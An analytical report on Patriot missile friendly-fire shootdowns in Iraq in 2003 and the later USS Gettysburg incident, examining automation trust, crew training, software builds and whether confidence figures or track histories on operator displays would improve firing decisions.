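Hawley and colleagues also cite a finding that more reliable automated systems do more damage when they fail, because people have less reason to expect the failure. This helps explain why good crews might fail. The ballistic missile label was correct nine of the ten times American crews fired on it, so trusting it would have seemed right almost every time.

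### The Defense Science Board

Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, commissioned the Defense Science Board's study in June 2003, according to SpaceNews. Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, led the task force. Its other members included engineers, consultants and people from defence companies. Its job was to identify lessons from Patriot's performance in Iraq and judge whether the Army could apply them to Patriot and its planned successor.

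The task force relied heavily on the people who ran the programme. An official from the Army's missile defence office, who was also the task force's government adviser, gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting, and Raytheon later briefed it on Patriot's performance. The Defense Science Board still criticised the way Patriot worked, and the criticism carries more weight because the panel had these ties.

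The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" but named three shortfalls, the first of which was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". Its members had seen this in many training exercises and were "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. They wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode 4 and add protections such as safe return corridors. The Tornado was flying a published return procedure when it was shot down, which shows that a corridor achieves little if planners don't coordinate it with the batteries below.

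The next shortfall was situational awareness, meaning an accurate picture of what is in the air and what it is doing. The Board wrote that the military was "a long way" from having Patriot, radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships share their data and match their tracks, though commanders tended to assume they did. Communication links, track matching and overall network design were all inadequate. A battery could be "very much alone", connected most closely to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that link was weak.

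The Board thought both problems went beyond Patriot. Its remaining criticism was of Patriot itself, whose "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" seemed poorly matched to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The public summary mentions displays only in that list and in the proposed solution of more operator involvement and control. The formal recommendations call for more operator oversight of "major system actions" but do not mention displays.

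The list of briefings suggests that the console was not a main subject. Only one of its 40 entries, a discussion of software tabs, clearly refers to what operators used on the screen, while the task force spent a whole meeting on IFF. But titles are a crude guide, because a briefing on friendly fire or training could easily have covered the console, and the secret report may contain much more about it.

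Hawley quotes two unclassified passages from the full report that describe the remedy in more detail. One recommends moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, in which operators understand and control the steps of an engagement. The other recommends training in confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such training is nearly the opposite of a rote drill, because the crew can't know in advance which response is correct.

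Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the Board's report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That may well be true, but it does not answer the criticism that the design suited a different kind of war.

### Would a fuller label have mattered?

All the public accounts of the launches include a wrong missile label. None of the published American findings cites the lack of a confidence measure or a record of the track alongside the label as a problem. The wrong label and the missing information are separate issues, because a wrong label can mislead a crew however much information comes with it.

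Several of the findings do not depend on what the screen showed. A better display could not have made the Tornado's transponder work or given the battery identifications that nobody had sent it. In the F/A-18 case, the order to ready the launchers triggered the shot before anyone had examined the track, so nobody would have read additional information on the console unless it had been impossible to miss.

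The training problem mostly belongs with these findings. A crew that has learned to respond to a symbol may respond the same way when a number appears beside it. The number could become part of the drill, with a rule to fire above some threshold. The Army board complained that crews had not learned to exercise judgment, and a display can inform their judgment but can't teach them to use it.

The best evidence that the bare label contributed to the shootdowns is that the Board included displays among the problems. The research laboratory's idea of undisciplined automation supports this indirectly, because if nobody had worked out what the operators were supposed to do, it is unlikely that anyone had worked out what they needed to see. Hawley and colleagues write that a person monitoring an automated system has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes both expertise and displays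 suited to supervision. Their point was about automated systems in general, and they did not apply it to Patriot's missile symbols.

Hawley claims that users did not know the computer was fallible. The Army had not told crews that the label was sometimes a poor guide. They might have learned this from a confidence figure, but they could also have learned it in the classroom. Hawley does not include the console in his list of places that information about misclassification failed to reach.

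His later writing plays down the role of the equipment further. In Armed Forces Journal, he argues that Patriot's problems in managing an air battle had more to do with the lack of a properly functioning "work system", the whole chain of people and posts that leads to a shot, than with the design of individual items. He adds that situational awareness takes far more than icons on a screen. As a specialist in human performance, he would be expected to stress people and organisation, but he also had better access to the evidence than almost anyone else who has written publicly about it.

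Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, proposed studying displays that change with the situation as a possible way to help operators who lose track of what an automated system is doing. He also cited a warning that such displays could give operators several "keyhole" views of the world and no peripheral vision. A window of detail about one suspicious track could have that effect by drawing attention away from the friendly aircraft around it.

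Based on the public evidence, the bare label probably made the errors harder to catch, but the inquiries provide much stronger evidence for the other causes. The argument that the display was at fault relies on a single word in the Board's list and on inferences from what operators would have needed.

### The case for trusting the automation

The Board described largely automatic operation of Patriot, and trust in its software, as what "would be needed for heavy missile attacks", which involve many targets and leave little time to respond.

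If 50 missiles arrived together, the crew had 90 seconds (the time the Arms Control Association gives for a FROG-7), and examining one track took 15 seconds (an invented figure), the crew could examine six and would have to leave the other 44 to the computer or let them through. Hawley criticises automatic mode but accepts this. He writes that people who insist on close control during a saturation attack, one meant to overwhelm the defence with numbers, could be unable to cope, and that trusting the automation too little is also a mistake.

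The labels would also be more reliable in such an attack. The invented classifier from the earlier example recognises 99 percent of missiles and mislabels one aircraft in 10,000. With 50 friendly aircraft in the air during the attack, it would produce on average 49.5 true missile labels and 0.005 false ones, so about 99.99 percent of its missile labels would be right, compared with about 68 percent in the conditions of 2003. Real attacks are messier, because missiles can break up and give the computer more objects to sort, as Iraq's Scuds did in 1991. Still, with the same software, trusting the label could be sound in a mass attack and dangerous in Iraq.

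Patriot crews engaged about one missile every three days, so Iraq never came close to overwhelming the system with numbers. But each missile left crews little time to react, and the coalition cut that time further by trying to intercept at high altitude in case the warheads were chemical. Nobody could have known in advance that the attacks would stay so small.

The Air Force overcorrected after the F/A-18's loss by withdrawing Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission. Hawley writes that this effectively took the system out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, which he attributes to luck.

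Coyle thought a middle course was possible. He told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in the decision to fire without much delay, and that commanders should tell them which friendly aircraft were likely to fly over. The second suggestion is attractive because crews would get the information before an engagement, when they have plenty of time.

In 2004 Hawley's team recommended effective human supervision of Patriot, but by 2017 he was writing that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. People are bad at staying alert for rare events and at taking over suddenly when one occurs. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. This is a serious problem for the Board's remedy, which gives more control to operators who may not be able to use it well. The Board also expected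 that crews in future wars would have to conduct missile defence and air defence at the same time, trusting the computer about some tracks and questioning it about others.

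## Changes to software, command and training after 2003

The Army issues Patriot's software in numbered releases called post-deployment builds and has tested several since the war. The services have also changed who may order a shot and what crews learn. The table shows which part of the system each change affected. The software entries are partly inferences, because the public documents describe aims and test results but not the code.

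| Change | Date | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force withdraws batteries' authority to fire | 2003 | Chain of command |
| Build 6 | Tested 2006–07 | Software, probably including the classifier |
| Fire coordination centre at the battalion | Tested with build 6 | Chain of command |
| Lessons in questioning a label | In place by 2017 | Training |
| Builds 6.5 and 7 | Tested 2008–13 | Software, with few public details |
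| Build 8 | Tested 2016–17 | Identification, handling of false tracks, and display hardware |
| Build 8.1 | Tested by 2024 | Display |
| Integrated Battle Command System | First operational test finished 2022 | Chain of command, and the radars behind a track |

### Permission to fire

The Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire after the F/A-18's loss and made no exception for self-defence, which had been the legal basis for the shot at the Tornado. Hawley reported in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

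The rule did not change the label, but someone outside the battery now had to agree to a shot, and the crew had to hold fire if nobody answered. That would probably have saved the Tornado, since the battery could reach its headquarters only by relay. It might also have saved Nathan White, because a radar aircraft had already reported his jet as friendly. Apart from the delay, the check adds little if the controllers' only information is the battery's report of a missile.

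Hawley adds that the Army changed Patriot's "kill chain", the steps and people between detection and a shot, to increase oversight of the decision to fire. He does not describe the new steps. He thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

### Build 6

Build 6 was the main software response to the shootdowns. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army developed it to address many of the faults that had surfaced in Iraq and were generally blamed for the friendly fire. He called the fixes wide-ranging but did not list them. Misclassification was one of the known faults, so the engineers presumably changed the classification software. No public document shows whether they narrowed the anti-radiation missile criteria, which the British board had criticised.

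The Army tested the build in a "limited user test", in which soldiers operate the equipment. According to *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, DOT&E's fiscal 2006 report on the system, the test began in August 2006 at Fort Bliss, where a simulator fed targets to Patriot equipment. It moved to Colorado in September for trials with other defence systems and ended in November with sustained operations on a range. In three flight tests, Patriot hit two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target. These hits provide little evidence about false labels, because each target was the kind of threat Patriot was supposed to shoot.

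Hawley's team took part as the evaluator of human performance and found that shots at friendly aircraft (presumably simulated ones) were "still all-too-frequent". So were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Hawley gives no count. DOT&E's 2007 report does not mention friendly fire and describes Patriot's performance against cruise missiles and aircraft as mixed.

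The Army had only one simulator for the test, so it could test only one battery at a time. It could not recreate the situation before White's death, when crews at two batteries and a command post convinced one another that they were tracking a missile. DOT&E also recommended upgrading the simulators to model IFF. If the simulator had no realistic IFF, it could not reproduce a friendly jet with a failed transponder. DOT&E still listed this recommendation as open in 2012 but no longer listed it in 2013.

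In the trials with other systems, Patriot worked with them markedly better than it had in 2002, although some problems remained. This was encouraging, given the unmatched tracks in the F/A-18 case.

### More work for the operators

The Army Evaluation Center, which assessed the test for the Army, concluded that build 6 demanded more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. DOT&E reached the same conclusion for some operations and added that the build had increased some operators' workload. Both judgments rest on the same test, so they are not fully independent. Hawley interprets the results more bluntly, saying that if training stayed the same, Patriot was now too complex for its operators to use effectively.

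Mistaken shots in the test could have come from the software, the crew or both, as Hawley acknowledges. His team watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and found that it was completing its training events without reaching the required performance. The testers then rewrote some scenarios to work around the crews' weaknesses. The result was still a warning about what would happen in service, because real units would have used the same software with much the same training.

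By Hawley's account, his team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of build 6, with a promise to fix the problems later. The request for release largely ignored the shortcomings in training and human performance. Hawley was arguing for his own team's findings, but the gap he identifies in Army procedure would explain the outcome. As a condition of release, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct any equipment or software fault found in testing, but when a test exposed a fault in training, the evaluator could inform the commands that ran the schools and the units but not require them to respond.

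Patriot's software kept changing after 2003, but complaints about training barely changed. This may be because a programme office was responsible for every software fault, while nobody had to answer to the testers for a poorly prepared crew.

### The fire coordination centre

The same test included a new fire coordination centre inside the battalion's command post, modelled on the combat information center of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where a team tracks everything around the ship and directs its weapons. If the trial succeeded, this centre would fire Patriot's missiles instead of the battery's van and the battalion post, which usually did so together. Hawley writes that the Army was implicitly admitting it could no longer leave engagements to "two people inside a van".

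The centre had to show that it gave the team a better picture of the air and that the team could use that picture fast enough. These aims conflict because each person who checks a track takes some of the time available.

A Navy-style command centre would not obviously have prevented either shootdown. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its battalion, so the centre could not have seen what the battery saw. In the F/A-18 case, the order to fire already came from the battalion's post, and the friendly identification was available. A larger team might have included someone assigned to check it. Navy crews in such centres can also get a label wrong, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley lists that incident among the warnings that Patriot's evaluators had missed.

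In 2007 Hawley listed the centre among several forthcoming improvements. DOT&E's description of Patriot that year still included the battery vans and battalion posts, but not the centre. It is unclear whether the Army ever adopted it in this form.

### Teaching crews to question the label

The Army Research Laboratory published its training proposals in March 2006 in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco 2006). The report distinguishes routine expertise, which is enough when the equipment works as it should, from adaptive expertise, the ability to cope when the automation is wrong or the situation is confusing. Crews can build adaptive expertise only on a solid grounding in the routine. The report treats training for unreliable automation as a separate, unsolved problem. By the report's standard, a decision to shoot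 or hold fire is proper only if the crew reaches it by conscious problem-solving.

The researchers were not optimistic because soldiers had too little training time and changed jobs too quickly, the branch's traditional training was poor, and trainees might lack the motivation to become specialists. The Army did try some new methods and a reconfigurable simulator in the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the unit that had shot down White. Hawley called the trial a tentative first step.

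By 2017, he reported, training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Alpha Battery's officers had done something similar on their own when they examined the flight data of the second F/A-18 and held their fire.

Hawley does not explain what a query involves. It may resemble calling up a track's data on the 1987 console. If so, like the speed data in the F/A-18 case, it can reveal a label that does not fit the track but is much less useful when the track itself looks like a missile's.

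The earlier invented example had 8.9 true missile labels and 4.1 false ones, so 68 percent of the labels were right. Suppose that querying exposes half of the false labels but also leads crews to reject one true label in 100 by mistake. Crews would then accept about 8.8 true labels and 2.05 false ones, and 81 percent of the labels they accepted would be right. Almost one in five would still be wrong, and this calculation assumes that crews always have time to query.

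Hawley writes that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and that most of the new material was added to old courses. Operators still did not stay in the relevant posts long enough to become truly proficient.

### Builds 6.5, 7 and 8

The clearest official evidence that false labels persisted after build 6 comes from ground tests of the next release, build 6.5, in November and December 2008. According to DOT&E's 2009 report, Patriot met most of its objectives but sometimes misclassified targets, engaged targets it should have left alone, failed to engage targets it should have fired on, or used too many interceptors. DOT&E gives no numbers and does not say whether any of the wrongly engaged targets represented friendly aircraft.

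The Army had also hoped to test Mode 5, the encrypted IFF mode intended to replace Mode 4. It could not because the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American civil air traffic control, was worried that the Patriot interrogators could also transmit in Mode S, a civilian mode. The Army disabled the Mode S function to address this concern.

In May 2009 the Army tested the build 6.5 procedures for 102 critical tasks with soldiers. It confirmed 19 as written, made minor changes to another 19, rewrote 46 and was unable to test 18.

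The user test followed between November 2009 and July 2010. It was the first to link two simulators, so that a battalion could work from a combined air picture of two batteries, as in the F/A-18 case. DOT&E found that the build performed better against some kinds of threat and worse against others, and concluded that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

In ground tests of Build 7 in 2011 and 2012, Patriot sometimes failed to transmit messages properly and was worse at combining measurements from several batteries to locate a track. After the user test, which ended in January 2013, DOT&E again found that Patriot had improved against some threats and become worse against others. The Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy, so the crews varied widely in skill. It had also skipped a full trial of its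 procedures, and its procedures for some threats made the results worse.

Build 8 addressed the causes of the shootdowns most directly. Its stated purposes included better combat identification, Mode 5 IFF and fewer false tracks. A working Mode 5 would make a friendly aircraft easier to recognise, but it could not have helped the Tornado if the whole transponder had lost power. Reducing false tracks is more relevant to the F/A-18, at least if the events that led to White's death began with interference or stray reflections. The public reports do not give the rate of false tracks before or after the change.

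The Army tested build 8 from October 2016 to November 2017, and Patriot hit all five targets in the flight tests. But DOT&E found, as it had in the tests of builds 6, 6.5 and 7, that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. In its report for the following year, DOT&E judged build 8 at least as effective as build 7.

In January 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's upgrades, particularly when a test went off-script and operators met situations they had not trained for. He did not name the tests or say how often this happened. Most of the build 8 test was still to come, so he was probably describing build 7 and earlier releases. The wrongly engaged targets in the build 6.5 ground tests and DOT&E's repeated findings on training make his statement credible, but they cannot show whether build 8 solved the problem.

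The Army's tests had also left out much of what made 2003 difficult. In 2005 DOT&E recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and it was still asking for this in its report for 2017. Patriot had also never faced a realistic anti-radiation missile in flight, although that was the label given to the Tornado. The Army had found a suitable target before the build 6 test, but a higher-priority project took it. Eleven years later DOT&E was still calling for such a flight to check how well the Army's simulated anti-radiation missiles matched real ones, which no Army flight test had shown.

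### New screens

The displays seem to have been the last thing to change among those the Defense Science Board wanted changed. Shephard Media's *US successfully tests Patriot system* describes a new console in build 8, the Modern Man Station, with colour screens, touch controls and soft keys (buttons whose function depends on what the screen shows).

Build 8.1 added new display software, the Warfighter-Machine Interface. According to an article on Defence Online that presents Raytheon's view, it replaces "pixelated shapes" and a complicated directory with three-dimensional graphics, simpler status pages and a search function. Raytheon says its tests showed faster reactions and less potential for error during engagements. Dale (2022), a soldier in the Army's own test organisation, describes in *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades* a more user-friendly interface that should let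 the Army train soldiers faster.

None of these descriptions mentions a confidence figure for a label, a trail of a track's past positions, or a record of its earlier labels. No such change appears to be public for any build since 2003. One may exist, since the status pages could hold almost anything and DOT&E keeps many of its findings secret. But the claims made for the new interface are about speed and ease of use, which would not necessarily help a crew notice a wrong label. The crew that fired on the Tornado understood the symbol on its screen and reacted to it quickly.

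DOT&E found "new problems in human-systems integration" in build 8, meaning problems with the fit between the equipment and the people who use it. Its only recommendation that year was that the Army fix them. The details are in a secret report of April 2018. Build 8 introduced a new console, the Modern Man Station, which may have caused some of the problems, but this is a guess.

Work related to the classifier also continued. The U.S. Army's fiscal 2018 budget request included money for combat identification and for defence against anti-radiation missiles. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had wanted closer oversight if the upgrades tested with builds 8 and 8.1 needed further development, but the Pentagon only partly agreed. DOT&E finished a report on the build 8.1 user test in fiscal 2024.

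### The Integrated Battle Command System

The largest change may be the Integrated Battle Command System, which moves the engagement decision out of the Patriot van. The system connects Patriot's radars and launchers to the Army's Sentinel air-surveillance radars. Soldiers in engagement operations centres use it to direct the radars and the response to air threats. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* covers the programme that provides it. Its purpose is similar to that of the 2006 fire coordination centre, but it also adds another kind of radar.

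The Sentinel radar could provide the check that was missing in both shootdowns. If Patriot labelled a jet as a missile, a Sentinel tracking the same jet might show an ordinary aircraft. The Sentinel would be less help in exposing a false ballistic missile track, because it is mainly used to find aircraft and other low-flying threats, and its failure to detect a ballistic missile would not prove that there was none. The benefit depends on how the network combines data from the radars and whether operators can see when the data conflict. If the software resolves a conflict before anything reaches the screen, the operator will again see a single category.

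The Army completed the first full operational test in October 2022, and a secret evaluation by DOT&E informed the decision on full-rate production in April 2023. The system took part in another Army test campaign that November, and DOT&E approved a plan for a follow-on operational test in the 2025 campaign. There is no public evidence that the system's screens show how certain a track's classification is.

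## Whether confidence and track history improve such decisions

Evidence on whether a confidence figure or a track history would help Patriot crews has to come from other settings, mostly flight simulators and laboratory tasks, where researchers can control how often an automated aid is wrong.

### Pilots and a changing confidence figure

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of aircraft icing, McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

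Pilots who saw the changing figure had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that information about the case at hand can be more useful than a general reliability figure. Even a Patriot crew that knew exactly how often missile labels were wrong would have been in the same position as the less successful pilots.

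The result may not carry over fully to Patriot, because much of the benefit seems to have come from pilots correcting their first response. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft behaving badly and try something else. A Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight, but it gets little feedback before the hit. The pilots also had many approaches to learn what the confidence figure meant, whereas a Patriot crew might see only one false missile label in a war.

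*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes a related experiment with 27 pilots and 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display, which describes the situation, and nine had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if it came as a command or the icing condition was unfamiliar.

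A missile symbol is technically a status display because it describes a track, but Patriot crews had learned to react to it quickly, so in practice it worked much like a command. The worst combination in the icing experiment was an unfamiliar situation and a wrong command, which fairly describes what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced. However, the experiment used small groups of nine and did not test a display of confidence.

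### Seeing the machine's answer first

The Army had its own relevant evidence before the war. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 pictures of terrain. Each picture appeared for three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. A computer aid displayed its assessment of whether a soldier was present, and the students then had unlimited time to answer.

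The researchers told the students that the aid was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on their group. The students' error rate was 27 percent when the aid was wrong and 13 percent when it was right. If they had ignored the aid, the two rates should have been about equal, assuming the aid's mistakes did not fall mainly on the hardest pictures. The students evidently followed some of the aid's mistakes, and they relied on it too much whichever reliability figure they had heard.

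This counts against the simplest remedy, telling crews how often the label is wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that the figure might have had more effect if the students had received it throughout the task, not just near the start. McGuirl and Sarter's results support this suggestion, although their figure tracked the aid's confidence in the current case rather than repeating an average.

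In other experiments by the same team, students recorded their own answer before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine their reward, which was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten random trials. Even among students who learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own answers. Seeing the aid's answer after recording their own had led students to rely on it too little.

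A Patriot console could use this effect by showing a track's speed, height and past course for a moment before its label. Operators might then form their own view of the track and be more likely to notice a wrong label. But the coupon experiments suggest they might also reject correct labels. Students choosing how to earn coupons are also in a very different situation from soldiers who think a missile is coming at them.

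### What calibration requires

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 70 percent of the labels shown with 70 percent confidence should be correct. In symbols, P(label is right | figure shown is q) = q for every q.

Confidence figures must be calibrated to be useful, but calibration is not enough. If Patriot shows 100 missile labels and 68 are right, as in the middle case of the earlier base-rate example, a console that showed "68 percent" beside every label would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a crew tell the true labels from the false ones. A more useful console, also calibrated, might show 95 percent beside 60 labels, 57 of them right, and 27.5 percent beside the other 40, 11 of them right. A badly calibrated console might show 95 percent beside all 100, though only 68 are right.

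The table gives the results if crews fire only when the figure is at least 90 percent. All the numbers are invented.

| Figure on the console | Labels fired on | False labels fired on | Real missiles let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% on every label | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 95% on 60 labels, 27.5% on 40 | 60 | 3 | 11 |
| 95% on every label | 100 | 32 | 0 |

With the badly calibrated console, the crew fires on every false label and believes it has been careful. Such a figure can therefore mislead more than a bare label. A crew that sees only a symbol might remember from training that labels are sometimes wrong and look for other evidence, but a crew that sees 95 percent may think the chance of error has already been taken into account. In 2003 the difference might have been small, since by Hawley's account crews were already treating the label as certain.

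The 90 percent threshold also needs a justification. Let p be the chance that the label is right, M the harm from letting a real missile through, and F the harm from shooting a friendly aircraft. Firing is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or when p is greater than F / (F + M). A threshold of 90 percent therefore implies that shooting a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a missile through.

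At Karbala, commanders expected chemical warheads. If they had considered a missed missile four times as bad as a lost aircraft, the threshold for firing would have been a 20 percent chance that the track was a missile. The crew would then have fired even on tracks with labels marked 27.5 percent. A well-calibrated display would not have changed that decision, because a confidence figure matters only if it can fall on either side of the threshold.

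Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a new place. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier in trials where half the tracks are missiles and half are aircraft, and it gives one kind of track a 99 percent chance of being a missile. Such a track is then 99 times as common among missiles as among aircraft. In airspace with 1,000 aircraft for every missile, the odds that it is a missile are only 99 to 1,000, or about 9 percent. The console would still show 99 percent unless someone had adjusted the classifier for the traffic.

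### Whether fixed criteria could produce a figure

The aid in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment was a neural network, which normally produces graded outputs that engineers can turn into a confidence figure. If Patriot checked tracks against fixed criteria, as the British account of the Tornado shootdown suggests, its classifier produced no such figure to display.

Engineers could still derive a confidence figure from such a system. They could count how often past labels had been right, but this would give every track with the same label the same figure. They could also measure how comfortably a track met each criterion, for example how far its speed was above the minimum for an anti-radiation missile. That margin would separate borderline tracks from clear ones, but to convert it into a probability, the Army would need a large set of recorded tracks of known identity, including many friendly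 aircraft.

In 2003 the Patriot program probably lacked data on real anti-radiation missiles, since it had only simulated ones to test against. Any confidence percentage for the Tornado's label would therefore have depended heavily on guesses by Patriot's designers.

The classifier would also have trouble with cases its designers had not listed. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists four difficulties in combining evidence from different sources to identify a tracked object. The evidence may be imprecise, belong to a different object or conflict with other evidence, and the true answer may not be on the computer's list of possibilities. The Tornado is mainly an example of imprecise evidence. A false track is an example of the last difficulty if the list contains only kinds of missile and aircraft.

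A transferable belief model can represent these differences because it lets the computer assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. In an invented example, the computer might assign 0.4 to "missile", 0.5 to "missile or aircraft" and 0.1 to "none of these". To get a single figure for "missile", the usual method splits the 0.5 equally between missile and aircraft, which gives 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, and then divides by 0.9 to exclude "none of these", which gives about 72 percent. An operator who saw only that figure would not know that half of the belief was undecided between missile and aircraft.

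*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* holds that a system should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its users. It proposes the method for over-the-horizon targeting, which normally allows more time than missile defence. Three or four quantities for each track would probably be too many for a Patriot crew with a missile on its screen.

Another option is to leave out the percentage and show the facts that affect how reliable the label is. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes such an interface for a computer assistant that points out the location of an objective. The assistant is right in 70 percent of trials. The screen shows how old its data are and how many sensors detected the objective, either in words or through the number and brightness of circles. The assistant is wrong whenever the data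 are more than 24 hours old or come from only one sensor, so a user who learns this rule can always tell when to ignore it.

Real cues are much less dependable. Echo Battery's screen reportedly showed that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile, which was in effect a count of sensors, and this reinforced a wrong label.

A record of the label's changes has a similar advantage over a percentage, because it reports what the computer did and needs no calibration. "Aircraft until four seconds ago" would be a true or false statement about what the label had been. The record would still depend on the computer having followed the same object throughout, so it has the problem the article describes, that evidence may belong to a different object. The history starts over if the radar loses a jet and picks it up again as a new track, and it mixes the labels of two objects if the computer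 wrongly joins their tracks.

### Reading it in ten seconds or a minute

Accounts of the Tornado shootdown disagree on whether the Patriot crew had about a minute or less than ten seconds to decide. Either way, an operator could probably read a confidence number or a short note such as "aircraft until four seconds ago" in a second or two, but deciding what to do about it is harder.

With ten seconds to decide, a crew could use the confidence figure only by applying a rule learned beforehand, such as holding fire below a certain percentage. If commanders can write that rule, the computer can apply it too. It could withhold automatic fire when a label is doubtful, or show the track as unknown until more measurements arrive. The choice of threshold would then matter more than the display, and commanders could make that choice calmly before the war.

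With a minute to decide, a crew could watch the confidence figure rise or fall as the radar collected more measurements, and ask someone else about the track. This would be closer to what McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did. The British board thought that the Tornado's label would probably have changed if the crew had waited. If so, a figure based on how well the jet matched the label's criteria might have begun to fall before the label changed, giving the crew an earlier reason to wait if they had not already fired.

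*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people who rely on AI advice need to adjust their trust when the system's performance fluctuates or other sources contradict it. Patriot crews in 2003 had little chance to do so, because their console apparently gave no sign that its performance had changed, and the information that contradicted the labels was elsewhere.

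### USS Gettysburg

A naval incident 21 years later is a rough test of how much a fuller label could help. On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was directing air defence for the warships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier group had launched its first strike on the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* reports that the carrier group then spent several hours defending itself against Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles and drones.

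As two F/A-18F Super Hornets came back to land, the Gettysburg's crew mistook them for cruise missiles and fired an SM-2 interceptor at each. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both shots between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. The first jet's crew saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, and nobody died. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

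The Navy released its investigation on December 4, 2025. The public version is 152 pages long and heavily redacted, and most of the details here come from press reports. Those reports do not separate the computer's part in the missile identification from the crew's, so the case is more relevant to the general problem of trusting a wrong identification than to Patriot's classifier.

The crew had much less reliable information than it thought. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest list of faults. The ship's IFF equipment failed intermittently, sometimes displaying old returns, not showing Mode 5 replies, or not matching replies to tracks from the network that shares radar data between ships. Link 16, the radio network over which friendly aircraft report their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. On the night of the shootdown it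 was down for about three hours and came back a little over two hours before the shots.

The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D radar aircraft had trouble with its radar too. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, because nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

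Air Force Times reports that people on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were tagged "unknown". The ship had not taken part in planning the night's strike, and by TWZ's account it had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Not every unit involved had received the plan for defending the group with its own aircraft. The cruiser's captain was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles.

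A confidence figure might have made this worse. Suppose friendly aircraft answer 99 percent of IFF challenges when the equipment works, and missiles never answer. An unanswered challenge is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so a computer would multiply the odds of a missile by 100. But if the interrogating IFF system has failed and receives no replies, silence is equally likely from either and should not change the odds. A computer that did not account for the fault would display a precise-looking figure that overstated the odds of a missile a hundredfold.

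The Patriot battery could not have known that the Tornado's transponder had failed, but the Gettysburg's faults were on board, so its systems could have warned the crew. Marking each track without a reply with a plain notice that IFF was unreliable would have been more useful than showing a percentage.

Track history might have helped more. TWZ reports that the first jet was set up as a tanker and had refuelled the second shortly before. Cruise missiles do not meet, fly together and then line up to land on a carrier, and a few minutes of the jets' past course would probably have shown this behaviour. But the reduced radar coverage may have left gaps in the record, and gaps make it hard to tell which earlier track belongs to which jet.

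The investigators found that people across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not push back hard enough on the captain's decision to fire, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

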